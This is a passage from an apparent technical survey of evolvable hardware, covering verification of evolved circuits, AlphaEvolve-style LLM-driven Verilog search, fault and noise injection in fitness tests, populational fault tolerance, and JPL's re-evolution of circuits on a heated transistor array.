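Proving that a candidate is equivalent to the reference can still take too long, especially for large multipliers. It tends to be easier if the two circuits are similar, because the solver can match parts of them and compare those parts separately. This suits a search that starts from a correct circuit and changes a few gates at a time. When the solver finds an error, the search can add the input that exposed it to the fitness test, so later candidates with the same fault fail immediately.

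Equivalence checking needs a reference, which an image filter does not have. Any mistake in the reference carries over to the candidate. Equivalence checking also covers only the logic, so engineers have to check separately that the signals settle in time.

### Evolved logic in current chip design

For uses that tolerate small errors, such as image processing, researchers evolve approximate circuits that are less accurate but need less area or power. The four-gate adder could be one of these. It is wrong in only one case, where it outputs 0 instead of 2, so if it adds only the lowest bits of two 8-bit numbers, the total is never off by more than 2. A formal check can prove such a limit by showing that no input produces a larger error. Counting correct bits, as in Sekanina's experiments, would be a poor fitness test here because it treats an error in the highest bit the same as an error in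 the lowest.

Evolution has also contributed to a commercial processor. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which large language models propose changes to computer code, automatic tests score each version, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which versions to develop further. Google applied it to an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication in its AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), that engineers had already optimized heavily. AlphaEvolve rewrote the circuit's description in Verilog, a standard chip-design language, and removed some unnecessary bits.

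The new version had to pass checks that it still performed the same function, and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct. Google then included it in an upcoming chip. Google DeepMind calls the verification robust but does not say whether it included a formal equivalence check. The gain was modest, since the software that later converts Verilog into gates found the same improvement independently. But because the change was in Verilog, engineers could read and check it with their usual tools, which is rarely possible with a circuit that exploits the physics of one chip.

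Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now regularly uses the system to design TPUs. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. The announcement does not explain how engineers verified the circuit or say whether it is the one from 2025. Formal proof would be particularly valuable for a counterintuitive design, because an engineer reading it is less likely to spot an error.

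Other groups have developed similar systems. *EvolVE* (2026) uses evolutionary search with language models to improve Verilog designs. It scores each design by the product of its power, delay and area, and reports reductions of up to 66% in this product, with a geometric mean of 17%. *POET* (2026) concentrates on power consumption. It also criticizes some rival systems for using tests written by a language model, which are often unreliable, and another for using a simplified equivalence check that cannot guarantee that two circuits match.

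POET instead simulates the circuit to obtain the expected outputs, so a language model cannot get them wrong. But its test is still a list of inputs. Unless that list is complete, a rewritten circuit could pass but differ from the original on an input missing from the list, as the four-gate adder does.

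## Adding noise and faults to the fitness test

Miller and Hartmann point out in *Untidy Evolution* that digital gates tolerate small changes in input voltage, but systems built from those gates are fragile when one gets stuck at a fixed value. An evolutionary search can select for tolerance of both disturbances by including them in the fitness test. The test might add random noise to a signal, make a gate fail some of the time, or disable a component.

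Noise lowers the scores of circuits that need exact values. Suppose circuit A scores 1 when a certain delay is within 1% of its nominal value and 0 otherwise, while circuit B scores 0.8 whenever the delay is within 20%. Without noise, A scores higher. If each test shifts the delay randomly by up to 10% either way, A works in a tenth of the tests and averages 0.1, while B still averages 0.8.

Averaging over noise can also make the search easier. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) argue in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that noise reduces the differences in fitness between similar genotypes, so evolution can improve a circuit in small steps instead of facing abrupt jumps. Roboticists were already studying whether noise in a simulator helps controllers work on real robots.

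### Random noise and lists of faults

When the test draws fresh noise each time, the natural score is the mean over several draws. A worst-case score depends too much on the number of draws. A circuit that fails in 5% of draws has a 77% chance of passing all five draws in a test, but only a 0.6% chance of passing all 100 in a longer one.

Component faults are easier to list. A common model is the stuck-at fault, in which a signal or memory bit stays at 0 or 1 whatever the rest of the circuit does. A circuit with s signals has 2s single stuck-at faults, so the fitness test for a small circuit can try them all and use the lowest score. The mean could hide a rare but serious weakness, as it could in tests on several chips.

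How much weight the faults deserve depends on how often they occur. If a fraction p of devices develop a fault, the average score in use is

(1 − p) × F₀ + p × F_fault

where F₀ is the score without faults and F_fault is the mean score with one. With p = 1%, a circuit that scores 1.00 without faults and 0.50 with them averages 0.995. One that scores 0.98 and 0.95 averages about 0.980. The first is better for a cheap toy, but the second may be better where a badly degraded device could hurt someone.

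### A robot controller with 32 bits of memory

*Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* (Thompson, 1995) applies these ideas to a circuit that keeps a two-wheeled robot away from the walls of a rectangular enclosure. The circuit receives echo pulses directly from two sonars and generates the pulses that drive the motors. It is built around a small memory with four input lines that select one of 16 addresses, each holding two bits. Evolution set those 32 bits, the clock speed, and whether each of six signals was synchronised to the clock or passed straight through.

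Each candidate ran on the real circuit and drove the real wheels, which spun in the air while a simulator supplied the sonar echoes. With a population of 30, the search took about 40 generations to find a controller that reliably moved the robot to the middle of the enclosure and kept it near there. The controller also worked when the robot was on the ground.

Thompson then measured how well the controller coped with faults, although the search had not included any. For each memory bit, only one of the two stuck-at faults can do harm, since a bit that should be 0 is unaffected by being stuck at 0. He therefore reversed each of the 32 bits in turn and gave the controller sixteen 90-second runs with each fault. He found the controller quite robust, and the robot's visible behaviour matched the scores. He could not tell how much of this robustness came from evolution and how much from the design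 of the memory circuit.

These measurements add up to 12.8 hours for a single controller. Even with one run per fault, testing 30 candidates would take 24 hours per generation. Thompson considered testing every candidate with every fault too slow for all but the smallest systems.

Testing each candidate with a few random faults is faster, but the scores depend partly on luck. If two of the 32 faults disable a controller and the test uses four different faults, the controller avoids both 76% of the time. It can then outrank a better controller that was tested with a fault that slightly lowered its score.

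Thompson proposed evolving the faults alongside the circuits. Daniel Hillis had done something similar with sorting networks, which put numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons. His networks soon sorted all but a few test cases correctly, but nobody could predict which cases would remain difficult. Hillis therefore evolved a second population of test cases, which scored well when they exposed errors. This worked better than just varying the test cases. In hardware, the same method would concentrate testing on the faults that still cause trouble. Thompson warned that the two populations might cycle, with circuits losing tolerance of old faults as they gained tolerance of new ones.

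A simpler method is to keep track of the worst fault. In each generation, the apparatus tests one representative controller with each of the 32 faults in turn to find the most harmful. Every candidate then runs once without a fault and once with that fault. When the population evolves to tolerate it, another becomes the worst and replaces it in the test. The table shows how much time this would save for Thompson's population of 30, assuming 90-second runs.

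| Tests in each generation | Time |
|---|---|
| Every candidate without faults | 45 minutes |
| Every candidate without faults and with all 32 faults | 24.8 hours |
| Every candidate without faults and with the worst fault, after a full test of one representative | 2.3 hours |

The shortcut assumes that the same fault is the worst for most of the population. That is plausible once the candidates are closely related, which Thompson and colleagues expect for most of a hardware search. But a fault that has dropped out of the test can become harmful again, as it can when the faults are evolved. The full test of the representative should reveal such a fault, but only after the population has changed.

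The choice of fault has to change during the search. Thompson also tried making one harmful fault permanent and letting the population continue to evolve. Fitness fell sharply, and no controller matched the previous best, but after ten generations both the mean and the best scores had recovered. These controllers had evolved to work despite the faulty bit, but a circuit can also evolve to use a permanent defect as an ordinary component. Such a circuit may be no better at coping with other defects.

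### Messy gates

Miller and Hartmann studied random disturbances in a simulated component that they called a messy gate. It is based on a multiplexer, which uses a control input c to choose between two other inputs, a and b. The messy version accepts any real number and adds an error to its output:

y = (1 − c)a + cb + mr

Here r is a random number between −1 and 1, and m sets the size of the error, or messiness. With m = 0 and inputs of 0 or 1, the gate is an ordinary digital multiplexer. Unlike real digital gates, messy gates do not restore a signal to a clear 0 or 1. Only the circuit's final outputs are rounded, so errors can build up from gate to gate.

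With m = 0.25, for instance, a chain of two gates can shift a signal by at most 0.5, but a third gate can take the error past the rounding threshold. If each gate passes on one input, a 0 will come out above 0.5 in about one case in 48.

The task was to multiply two two-bit numbers. The circuit had four inputs and four outputs, so a full test checked 64 output bits. For each of six noise levels between 0 and 0.25, Miller and Hartmann evolved about 500 circuits. They scored each candidate with 15 sets of random errors and stopped the search when a circuit got all 64 bits right with every set.

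The search took an average of 2,000 generations without noise and more than 30,000 at m = 0.25. Each noisy candidate also needs 15 tests, so the total work is about 225 times that of a noise-free search that tests each candidate once.

Miller and Hartmann then tested the finished circuits 50 more times with new random errors. Scores fell slightly at the higher noise levels, although every circuit had scored perfectly on its last 15 tests. This is expected because a circuit that fails with 5% of error sets still has a 46% chance of passing 15 tests in a row. More tests would have excluded more of these circuits. Their paper, *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance*, describes the number of tests as a choice between computing effort and robustness.

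Tests also exposed the circuits to noise levels well above those used in evolution, up to m = 1. Those evolved with more noise did better than those evolved with less. They also tended to have fewer gates, probably because every extra gate adds another error. Their robustness may therefore come largely from their small size. To check this, one could evolve circuits without noise while rewarding small size, and compare them with noise-evolved circuits of the same size.

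In another experiment, Miller and Hartmann tested these circuits with faults that were not used during their evolution, fixing randomly chosen gate outputs at 1. They reserve the term fault tolerance for coping with unexpected problems, and this test comes close to that meaning. Small messy circuits showed no clear advantage over digital ones, so the researchers rewarded size to obtain circuits with up to 30 gates, and accepted some that made errors even without faults.

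Among these large circuits, the ones evolved at m = 0.25 lost performance more gradually than the digital ones as the number of faults rose from zero to six, even though the tests also included their usual noise. Circuits evolved with stuck-at faults in the fitness test were even more tolerant, but evolving them took more computing time. If the faults are known in advance, it therefore seems better to include them in the fitness test than to rely on noise for fault tolerance.

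In a final experiment, Miller and Hartmann drew each gate's error once and kept it fixed throughout the run. Some of the evolved multipliers used these errors to work with only six gates, whereas a digital multiplier of this kind appears to need at least seven. In one example, evolved at m = 0.4, the gates had fixed errors such as 0.40 and −0.39. The tests kept the same errors, so they do not show how the circuit would behave with different ones, but a circuit that depends on particular errors would probably fail. Thompson's tone discriminator had similarly adapted to the particular components on one chip.

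Hartmann and Haddow (2004) report further simulations with both noise and failing gates. The evolved adders and multipliers degraded gracefully, losing performance gradually as the noise and failure rates increased. Even if each gate has only a 1% chance of failing, independent of the others, a circuit of 20 gates contains at least one failed gate 18% of the time. This rises to 64% if each gate has a 5% chance of failing.

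A circuit whose average score falls gradually is not necessarily useful. In the two-bit multiplier, 50 of the 64 correct output bits are zeros, so a circuit that always outputs zero scores 50. A score of 57 is only halfway between that useless circuit's score and a perfect 64. For exact arithmetic, the share of tests with no errors would be a better measure.

### Oscillators on a real FPGA

Canham and Tyrrell (2002), in *Evolved fault tolerance in evolvable hardware*, included fault conditions in the fitness test for a simple oscillator on a Xilinx FPGA. When tested with realistic faults, the resulting oscillator was 12 times as fault-tolerant as a control oscillator. This is evidence that the method can work on commercial hardware as well as in simulation.

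The practical value of a twelvefold improvement depends on how many faults the control circuit survives. It could mean an increase from 5% of faults to 60%, or from 1% to 12%, in which case 88% of faults would still stop the new circuit. The result also comes from a single simple task, and the benefit might be smaller for a circuit in which more components are essential.

### Noisy scores

Random disturbances make it harder to tell which circuits are better. If the scores from repeated tests have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of n independent tests has a standard error of

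σ / √n

while the testing takes n times as long. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many tests. In the table, σ is 0.05 and one circuit is truly better than another by 0.02.

| Tests per circuit | Standard error of the mean | Chance that the worse circuit scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 29% |
| 16 | 0.0125 | 13% |
| 64 | 0.00625 | 1% |

The problem is worse when the search picks the highest score from a population. Among 30 equally good circuits, each tested once, the top score will be about 0.10 too high on average. Thompson and colleagues warn that elitism, always keeping the best candidate, is unreliable in noisy tests because nobody can be certain which candidate is best.

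As with random samples of chips, retesting the survivors and concentrating tests on the leading candidates both help. Testing 30 circuits four times each and the top five another 12 times each takes 180 tests, while testing all 30 circuits 16 times would take 480. The shorter scheme can still lose a good circuit that is unlucky in its first four tests.

A fixed list of faults avoids this problem if the test is otherwise repeatable, but the list grows quickly with the size of the circuit. A circuit of 30 gates has 60 single stuck-at faults on its gate outputs and 1,740 pairs of faults, while a circuit of 100 gates has 200 single faults and 19,800 pairs. Hartmann, Haddow and Lehre (2007) identify scaling to larger circuits as a major challenge for evolving tolerance of faults or noise.

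### From injected faults to heat and other chips

A circuit that tolerates a failed component may still stop working when it warms up. A typical fault test changes one part of the circuit and leaves the rest alone, whereas heat affects all the parts at once. For example, a circuit that takes a majority vote among three copies of a timer can survive the failure of any one copy. But if heat slows all three timers by the same amount, the vote can't correct the error and the circuit will give the wrong time.

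The fault tests on Thompson's robot controller provide little information about how it would behave at another temperature. Reversing a memory bit changes the circuit's response at one of 16 addresses. Heat would not change the stored bits, but it would alter the timing of signals that do not wait for the clock.

Independent noise has a similar limitation, because the errors partly cancel. In a chain of ten gates whose delays each vary at random by up to 10% either way, the standard deviation of the total delay is only about 1.8%. If heat slows every gate by 10%, the total delay also rises by 10%, which is more than five standard deviations. A circuit could pass thousands of noisy tests that never include a change that large.

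Noise can represent differences between chips more closely if each set of errors stays fixed for a whole test and changes before the next, so that each set acts like a different imaginary chip. Miller and Hartmann used 15 sets of gate errors in roughly this way, but they did not intend their gate as a realistic electronic model. A better model would also include errors shared by the whole chip, as Monte Carlo simulations of manufacturing do.

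To extend Canham and Tyrrell's experiment, an engineer could heat an oscillator evolved with faults and a control oscillator by the same amount on a real FPGA, then load both onto several others. If the oscillator evolved with faults kept its frequency better in both tests, selection for fault tolerance would also have made it more robust to heat and to a change of FPGA.

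## Fault tolerance that evolution produces without being asked

Testing candidates with faults can make a search many times longer, but an ordinary search may also provide some fault tolerance. When a fault disables the best circuit, another member of the final population may still work. The best circuit may also tolerate some faults itself, because selection tends to favour designs that keep working after small changes.

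### Other members of the population

Populational fault tolerance is the chance that, when a fault disables the best evolved circuit, another member of the same population still works. Gordon and Bentley credit the idea to Layzell, who showed that some classes of evolved circuit have this property without any selection for it. This tolerance differs from robustness because the device has to load a new configuration to recover. Thompson saw a similar effect when he moved his tone discriminator to another part of the chip and a different member of the population did best there.

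A fault that disables the best circuit in a population can leave others working, even late in a run, when most members are close relatives. Layzell found that the surviving circuits contained remains of an earlier best design that worked in a different way. These remains had persisted in redundant genes, the parts of a genotype that a circuit can lose without scoring lower. Unused components of the current design, which might have taken over from the broken part, did not seem to be responsible.

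Suppose the best circuit at generation 100 uses transistors 1 to 5 and scores 0.80. A mutation then connects transistor 6 and raises the score to 0.90, and the descendants of this circuit take over the population. Some of them still carry most of the older design, and occasionally a mutation disconnects transistor 6 again. If transistor 6 fails, the best circuit stops working, but those mutants still score about 0.80. If transistor 1 fails, the population probably contains no replacement, because every good circuit since generation 100 has depended on it.

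Layzell and Thompson tested this explanation on more than 80 evolved circuits, partly by tracing which components the circuits' ancestors had used. They then used it to predict whether a population would tolerate a given fault, and were right in over 80% of cases. How impressive this is depends on how often populations tolerated faults, because if they tolerated 70% of them, always predicting tolerance would be right 70% of the time.

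If the explanation is correct, the tolerance comes from building a circuit through successive improvements. An engineer who saves only the best circuit loses that tolerance. The replacement may also perform worse than the original, because it partly returns to a design that evolution had already improved on.

### Selection for circuits whose mutants still work

Mutation keeps changing the members of a population, so a design's long-term success depends on its mutants' fitness as well as its own. Thompson illustrated this with five-bit genotypes. The genotype 00000 had a fitness of 10, but every other genotype within three mutations of it scored zero. The genotype 11111 had a fitness of 9, and its five nearest neighbours each scored 5.

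Thompson started all 30 members of the population at 00000 and set the mutation rate to an average of one bit per genotype. After 200 generations, the population had nearly always moved to the region around 11111, although its peak was lower. A short calculation shows why. Each bit has a 20% chance of changing, so a copy of either genotype has a 33% chance of having no mutations and a 41% chance of having exactly one. The average fitness of the copies is about

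from 00000: 0.33 × 10 ≈ 3.3

from 11111: 0.33 × 9 + 0.41 × 5 ≈ 5.0

These runs left out the rule that automatically preserves the best candidate. When Thompson restored it, the population still moved if the fitness scores contained more than 10% noise or if the two peaks were equally high.

Thompson designed this example to produce the effect, so he also tried a more general model with 20 genes, in which each gene's contribution to fitness depended on ten others. He evolved a genotype, measured how much fitness it lost from each possible single mutation, and compared it with an equally fit genotype found by exhaustive search in another random instance of the model. Over 250 repetitions, the evolved genotypes lost 5% less fitness on average (0.19 instead of 0.20, for example). He called the improvement small and did not know whether it had any practical importance.

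### When a mutation resembles a fault

A circuit that tolerates mutations also tolerates faults that change it in the same way. In Thompson's robot controller, each of 32 genotype bits set one bit of memory, so a mutation from 0 to 1 had the same effect as a fault that left that memory bit stuck at 1. Likewise, if a neural network's genotype listed its connections, a mutation could have the same effect as a fault that broke or created a connection.

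How closely a fault resembles a mutation depends on the encoding. If one genotype bit controls several components, a mutation changes them all, whereas a fault may affect only one. Many faults have no equivalent mutation. A leaking transistor may produce a voltage that no switch setting would, and heat changes every component at once. Several simultaneous faults resemble several mutations, and Thompson expected the benefit to shrink as the number of faults grew.

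Thompson could not measure this effect in the robot controller, because he was unable to produce equally good controllers without evolution for comparison.

Gordon and Bentley describe experiments by Masner and colleagues which show that a circuit's encoding and size also affect its fault tolerance. In evolved sorting networks, fault tolerance first rose with size and then fell, so unused gates could not fully explain the tolerance. The decline was faster when the genotype encoded the network as a linear list rather than a tree.

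### How much robustness varies among logic circuits

Selection can increase robustness only if circuits that do the same job differ in how well they tolerate changes. *The evolvability of programmable hardware* (Raman and Wagner, 2010) measured these differences in simulated circuits with four inputs, four outputs and 16 gates in a 4 × 4 grid. Raman and Wagner encoded the circuits as lists of integers, as in Cartesian genetic programming. There are about 10⁴⁵ possible circuits and about 10¹⁹ possible functions. They drew 20 million circuits at random and studied examples that computed 1,000 different functions.

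A circuit's neighbours are the circuits that differ from it by one elementary change, such as a different gate type or a connection to a different source. Robustness here means the share of a circuit's neighbours that compute exactly the same function as it does. This share was typically more than half.

Circuits for the same function differed widely in robustness. In an example with nine gates, one circuit kept its function after 27.2% of single configuration changes, while another kept it after 75.3%. The second circuit was more robust without needing a larger array. Some of the robustness in the study came from gates that had no effect on the output, but circuits also tolerated changes to gates that did. Raman and Wagner found similar trends when they made single gates fail instead of changing the configuration.

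Judging by these figures, selection for robustness could be strong. If every offspring had one random change and only those with the correct function survived, the more robust circuit would leave 2.8 times as many survivors as the other (0.753 / 0.272). If descendants were as robust as their ancestors, it would have more than 160 times as many after five generations. In practice, the advantage would be smaller because many offspring have no harmful changes and descendants differ in robustness.

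An evolving population also needs a way to get from fragile circuits to robust ones. Raman and Wagner made up to 2,000 successive changes to each of 1,000 circuits, keeping only changes that preserved the function. On average, the final circuit differed from the first by 98% of the maximum possible. A search can therefore redesign a circuit almost completely while keeping it working at every step.

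Population size affects whether a search moves towards robust circuits. If there is less than one mutation per generation in the whole population, its members are identical most of the time, and the population drifts among working circuits regardless of how robust they are. Larger populations contain many mutants at once, so designs whose mutants still work can spread.

In *Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability* (2016), Hu and colleagues studied much smaller circuits, with two inputs, four gates and one output, and examined all 2²⁸ (about 268 million) of them. Random walks through these circuits were more likely to reach robust genotypes than fragile ones. This agrees with Thompson's argument, although a random walk does not include competition between candidates.

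Neither set of circuits included temperature or supply voltage as a variable. A logic circuit that tolerates 75% of changes is no better protected against heat than one that tolerates 27%, if both have time to settle. Raman and Wagner note that their results for circuits of up to 36 gates may not hold for circuits with thousands or millions.

### Comparing a stored population with injected faults

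The Jet Propulsion Laboratory group compared populational fault tolerance with the more direct method of including faults in the fitness test. In *Fault-Tolerant Evolvable Hardware Using Field-Programmable Transistor Arrays*, Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2000) evolved two circuits, each on a pair of transistor-array cells joined by six switches. Each fault left one of those switches stuck open or closed.

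The first circuit was an analog multiplier, which they evolved in simulation with a population of 128. The second was an XNOR gate, whose output is high when its two inputs are equal. They evolved it on real chips with a population of 200. After 60 generations without faults, they tested each population with six faults. When no member worked well enough, they resumed evolution with the fault present.

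| Result with each fault | Multiplier | XNOR gate |
|---|---|---|
| The best circuit still worked | 1 fault | 2 faults |
| Another member of the population worked | 2 faults | 2 faults |
| No member worked well enough | 3 faults | 2 faults |

The populations therefore covered four of the nine faults that harmed the best circuits. These faults suited the method unusually well because each one locked a switch in one position, and a single genotype bit controlled that switch. In the multiplier search, mutation changed each bit with probability 0.04, so about one new candidate in 25 had any given switch flipped. A candidate that already had the switch in its stuck position would work equally well with or without the fault.

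For comparison, Keymeulen and colleagues ran searches that included faults in the fitness test and averaged the scores. The population method scored on average 1.4% higher for the multiplier, with 20% fewer circuit tests, and 9.5% higher for the XNOR gate, with 57.1% fewer tests. They concluded that evolution without faults gave better performance in less computing time for the same degree of fault tolerance.

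The multiplier search with faults tested 128 candidates in seven conditions for 50 generations, or 44,800 tests. The search without faults needed only 7,680, but resuming evolution for three of the faults took another 28,160. The total of 35,840 is 20% lower than for the search with faults, but nearly four-fifths of those tests take place after a fault has occurred. A spacecraft might have to run those tests while its circuit was out of action.

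But a device may never develop most of the faults on the list. If it develops none, the population method saves 83% of the tests. The advantage also grows with the length of the list, because a search that includes every fault must test every candidate with each fault.

The averages don't compare the methods on equal terms. Keymeulen and colleagues resumed evolution only for the population method, so some of its scores came from circuits adapted to one particular fault. They also averaged over ten conditions: no fault, the six faults, and three reversed faults that left a switch stuck in the opposite position. For the multiplier, they had chosen the original faults to hold switches opposite to their settings in the best circuit. Reversing three of those faults therefore changed nothing in that circuit, so its fault-free performance counted four times in the average.

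The XNOR gate evolved with faults had three of them in its fitness test. This selected for a circuit that those faults could not affect, because all three switches were already in the positions where the faults would hold them. When the switches were stuck in the opposite positions, the best circuit's performance fell. It still worked, though less well, with three faults that had not been in the fitness test, so some of its tolerance was more general.

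Keymeulen and colleagues repeated the searches once and obtained similar results, but the evidence comes from two small circuits and faults in only six switches. It does not show how a stored population would cope with damaged transistors, several simultaneous faults or a change in temperature. The researchers list arbitrary faults and faults that do not resemble mutations as subjects for further work.

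The better method also depends on the product. A fixed chip cannot switch to another member of the population, so its one circuit has to tolerate the faults. Keymeulen and colleagues acknowledge that including faults in the fitness test has an advantage here. A reconfigurable device that can stop for repairs may do better if it normally runs the fastest or most accurate circuit and keeps a population in reserve.

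### Graceful degradation

Graceful degradation is a gradual loss of performance under faults or stress, rather than sudden failure. It describes a single configuration that keeps running. A device that gives wrong outputs until it finds another circuit does not degrade gracefully, even if the replacement is perfect.

Thompson's robot controller provides some evidence that evolution can produce fault tolerance without selecting for it, since the robot still behaved quite well with single memory faults. The XNOR gate that worked less well with unfamiliar faults provides a little more. Neither experiment shows what happens as faults accumulate. The messy-gate multipliers give better evidence of that because their scores fell gradually as the number of faults rose to six, but they were only simulated.

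Averaging over many circuits or many faults can make sudden failures look gradual. Suppose each new fault has a 10% chance of disabling a circuit completely and otherwise does no harm. The average score falls smoothly, to 90% after one fault, 81% after two and 53% after six, yet every circuit either works perfectly or has failed. Demonstrating graceful degradation therefore requires tracking individual circuits as faults accumulate. Raman and Wagner's measure cannot show graceful degradation either, because it records only whether a circuit still computes exactly the same function.

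### Storing, testing and switching circuits

A device that relies on populational fault tolerance needs little memory to store the population. The 200 XNOR genotypes of 62 bits each take about 1.5 kilobytes, and Thompson's 50 tone discriminators would take about 11 kilobytes.

Detecting a fault is harder. Keymeulen and colleagues propose measuring the circuit's performance continuously, which requires knowing what the output should be. That is easy in a laboratory, but a tone discriminator in use receives tones that nobody has labelled. The device could pause regularly to test itself with known inputs, but it would not detect a new fault until the next test.

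The search for a replacement also takes time. In the XNOR experiment, the slower input alternated at 50 Hz, so testing all four input combinations took 20 milliseconds. Testing all 200 members of the population would take four seconds, not counting the time to load them. If none worked, evolving for another 30 generations, as one fault required, would take at least two minutes. These delays might be acceptable in a scientific instrument but not in a circuit that controls a moving vehicle.

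An engineer who knows the likely faults can shorten the delay by testing the population in advance and recording which member works best under each fault. The device could then load the right circuit at once, if it can identify the fault as well as detect it. For unexpected faults, it could first try the members that differ most from the failed circuit and stop as soon as one works.

All of this assumes that the memory, the test equipment and the processor that chooses the replacement still work. Keymeulen and colleagues leave open how to protect them. A fault in the test equipment could make a working circuit appear broken and lead the device to replace it with a worse one.

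## Re-evolving circuits in extreme heat, cold and radiation

A stored population helps only if one of its members suits the changed hardware. Heat, cold and radiation can alter every transistor on a chip at once, and the stored circuits may all fail. The device can then run the search again and find a circuit that suits the altered transistors. *Evolvable Hardware for Extreme Environments* (Stoica, 2001) proposed this for NASA missions. *Re-Configurable Electronics Characterization under Extreme Thermal Environment* (Stoica, Lacayo and colleagues, 2005) calls it hardening by reconfiguration, as opposed to the usual hardening by shielding, insulation or special materials.

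### What each stress does to a transistor

The current through a transistor that is switched on is roughly

I = ½ μ C (W/L) (V − V_th)²

where V is the voltage on the gate (the control terminal) and V_th is the threshold voltage at which the transistor starts to conduct. The mobility μ measures how easily charge moves through the silicon, C is the gate's capacitance per unit area, and W and L are the transistor's width and length.

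Heat lowers a transistor's mobility, which reduces its current, and its threshold voltage, which increases it. Mobility falls roughly as the absolute temperature to the power of 1.5, so at 280 °C it is about 40% of its value at 27 °C. If the threshold also falls by a millivolt per degree, from 0.45 to 0.20 volts, a transistor with 1.8 volts on its gate carries 44% less current, while one with 0.6 volts carries almost three times as much. At about 0.9 volts, the two effects cancel. A circuit that relies on a certain balance of currents will therefore lose it, but connecting the same transistors differently may restore it.

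Heat also frees charge carriers in the silicon, about 100,000 times as many at 280 °C as at 27 °C, and these let current leak through transistors that should be off. When the freed carriers become as numerous as those added by doping, the transistor's behaviour changes drastically. *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) gives an expected limit of about 250 °C for individual low-voltage silicon devices.

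Cold has the opposite effects, some of them helpful. Patterson (2006) notes that certain devices perform better down to −196 °C, with less leakage. But the threshold voltage rises as the temperature falls. At a millivolt per degree, the transistor above would have a threshold of about 0.66 volts at −180 °C, so a gate voltage of 0.6 volts would no longer turn it on.

Radiation damages circuits mainly by leaving positive charge trapped in the insulating oxide. It knocks electrons loose, and most of them escape, leaving the positive charge behind. Trapped charge under the gate lowers the threshold voltage of n-type transistors and makes p-type ones harder to turn on. In the thicker oxide between transistors, it can open leakage paths that no transistor controls. The damage remains after the radiation stops, although some of the trapped charge drains away over time, a process called annealing.

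### From a failed test to a new circuit

The recovery loop is an ordinary intrinsic search with a monitor attached:

1. The device measures its circuit's output and calculates the error, using the same fitness function as in the original search.
2. If the error passes a set threshold, evolution resumes, preferably from the last population.
3. The processor loads each candidate into the stressed chip, applies the test inputs and scores the response.
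4. When a candidate's error falls below the threshold, the processor leaves it loaded and goes back to monitoring.

The search needs no diagnosis of what went wrong, because candidates can use damaged transistors or avoid them.

Restarting evolution from the last population saves time. Stoica, in *Evolvable Hardware*, describes a test on a circuit with a bell-shaped response, in which the experimenters disconnected wires between transistor arrays. A search from a random population took about as long as the original search. A search from the last population restored the circuit to 90% of its performance in about a third of the time. This is probably less effective when heat has changed every component, because the old population consists of variations on a design for cold transistors.

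### The transistor array and the hot-air torch

JPL ran most of these experiments on its FPTA-2, an 8 × 8 array of cells made in an ordinary 0.18-micrometre process. Each cell has 14 transistors joined by 44 switches, together with capacitors and programmable resistors. About 5,000 bits configure the whole chip, and they can also set switches partly open so they act as resistors.

A separate signal processor ran the evolutionary algorithm. Many circuit tests took less than two milliseconds each, and a typical run lasted about 20 seconds. Stoica reports that one room-temperature run found a rectifier after 82 generations and 8,200 tests, in about eight seconds. Evolving filters took about five minutes because the processor also had to analyse the frequencies in each output.

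The group heated the chip by blowing hot compressed air through a small hole in a ceramic shield. The rig could heat the silicon above 350 °C while keeping the package below 280 °C, which protected the package and its connections. Thermocouples above and below the silicon measured the temperature, and a controller held it to within 10 °C. The signal processor stayed at room temperature throughout, and Keymeulen and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed it had no faults.

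### Gates, rectifiers and filters in the heat

In each experiment, the group evolved a circuit at room temperature, heated the chip until the circuit failed and then resumed evolution at that temperature.

| Circuit | At 27 °C | Same configuration when hot | After re-evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate, simulated | Correct | Spurious output, growing towards 180 °C | Close to correct at 180 °C |
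| AND gate | Correct | Degraded at 240 °C | Correct at 240 °C |
| NOR gate | Correct | Degraded at 326 °C | Recovered at 329 °C |
| Half-wave rectifier | Error score about 4,500 | Degraded at 280 °C | Error score about 6,000 at 280 °C |
| Amplifier | Doubles the input voltage | Degraded at 245 °C | Recovered at 245 °C |
| Low-pass filter | Gain of 3 dB at 1 kHz, falling by about 14 dB at 10 kHz | Gain of −12 dB, falling by 4 dB, at 230 °C | Gain of 1 dB, falling by 7 dB, at 230 °C |

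NASA Tech Briefs explains the method using the AND gate that failed as the temperature rose to 180 °C, but that gate existed only in a circuit simulator. The later AND gate is better evidence because it was measured at 240 °C.

The rectifier had to copy a 2 kHz sine wave during half of each cycle and hold its output at 1 volt during the other half. Its error score is the sum of the deviations from this target over all the samples. The re-evolved circuit, which used only two of the chip's cells, scored 6,000 at 280 °C, compared with 4,500 for the original at room temperature. This difference is small, since random circuits averaged about 100,000.

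In the amplifier, one cell held a conventional, human-designed operational amplifier, and the evolutionary search configured three more cells in its feedback loop. This arrangement reduces what the search has to find and keeps a known design at the centre of the circuit. The input was a 1 kHz sine wave of 50 millivolts.

Re-evolution only partly restored the filter, which was meant to pass a 1 kHz tone and block a 10 kHz one. At room temperature, the filter amplified the higher tone about 19% as much as the lower one. Heat raised this to 62%, and re-evolution brought it down only to 46%. Re-evolution restored most of the lost gain but only a quarter of the lost separation between the tones. The fitness function added up errors at the test frequencies, so a candidate could greatly improve its score by amplifying the 1 kHz tone properly while still filtering poorly.

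Keymeulen and colleagues describe one recovery for each circuit and give no success rates. They also report that above 280 °C, parasitic currents in this chip grew so large that every switch behaved like a fixed resistor whatever its control voltage. Evolution works by setting the switches, so it could no longer change the circuit. The NOR gate's recovery at 329 °C seems to contradict this limit. The gate may have run on an earlier JPL chip with larger transistors, or the two experiments may have measured the temperature in different places.

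The group used simulation to evolve another AND gate for still hotter conditions, letting the search choose transistor sizes as well as connections. In simulation, the gate worked at 320 °C, while a conventional gate failed. Stoica cautions that the result needs to be confirmed in silicon because the model may be inaccurate.

Re-evolving a circuit in place shifts the narrow range in which it works without widening it, so a recovered circuit can fail when the chip cools. The AND gate evolved at 27 °C deteriorated as the chip warmed to 240 °C, and its replacement, evolved at 240 °C, deteriorated when the chip cooled to around 150 °C. Stoica calls such circuits "point solutions" that need continuous monitoring and further evolution.

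### Radiation experiments

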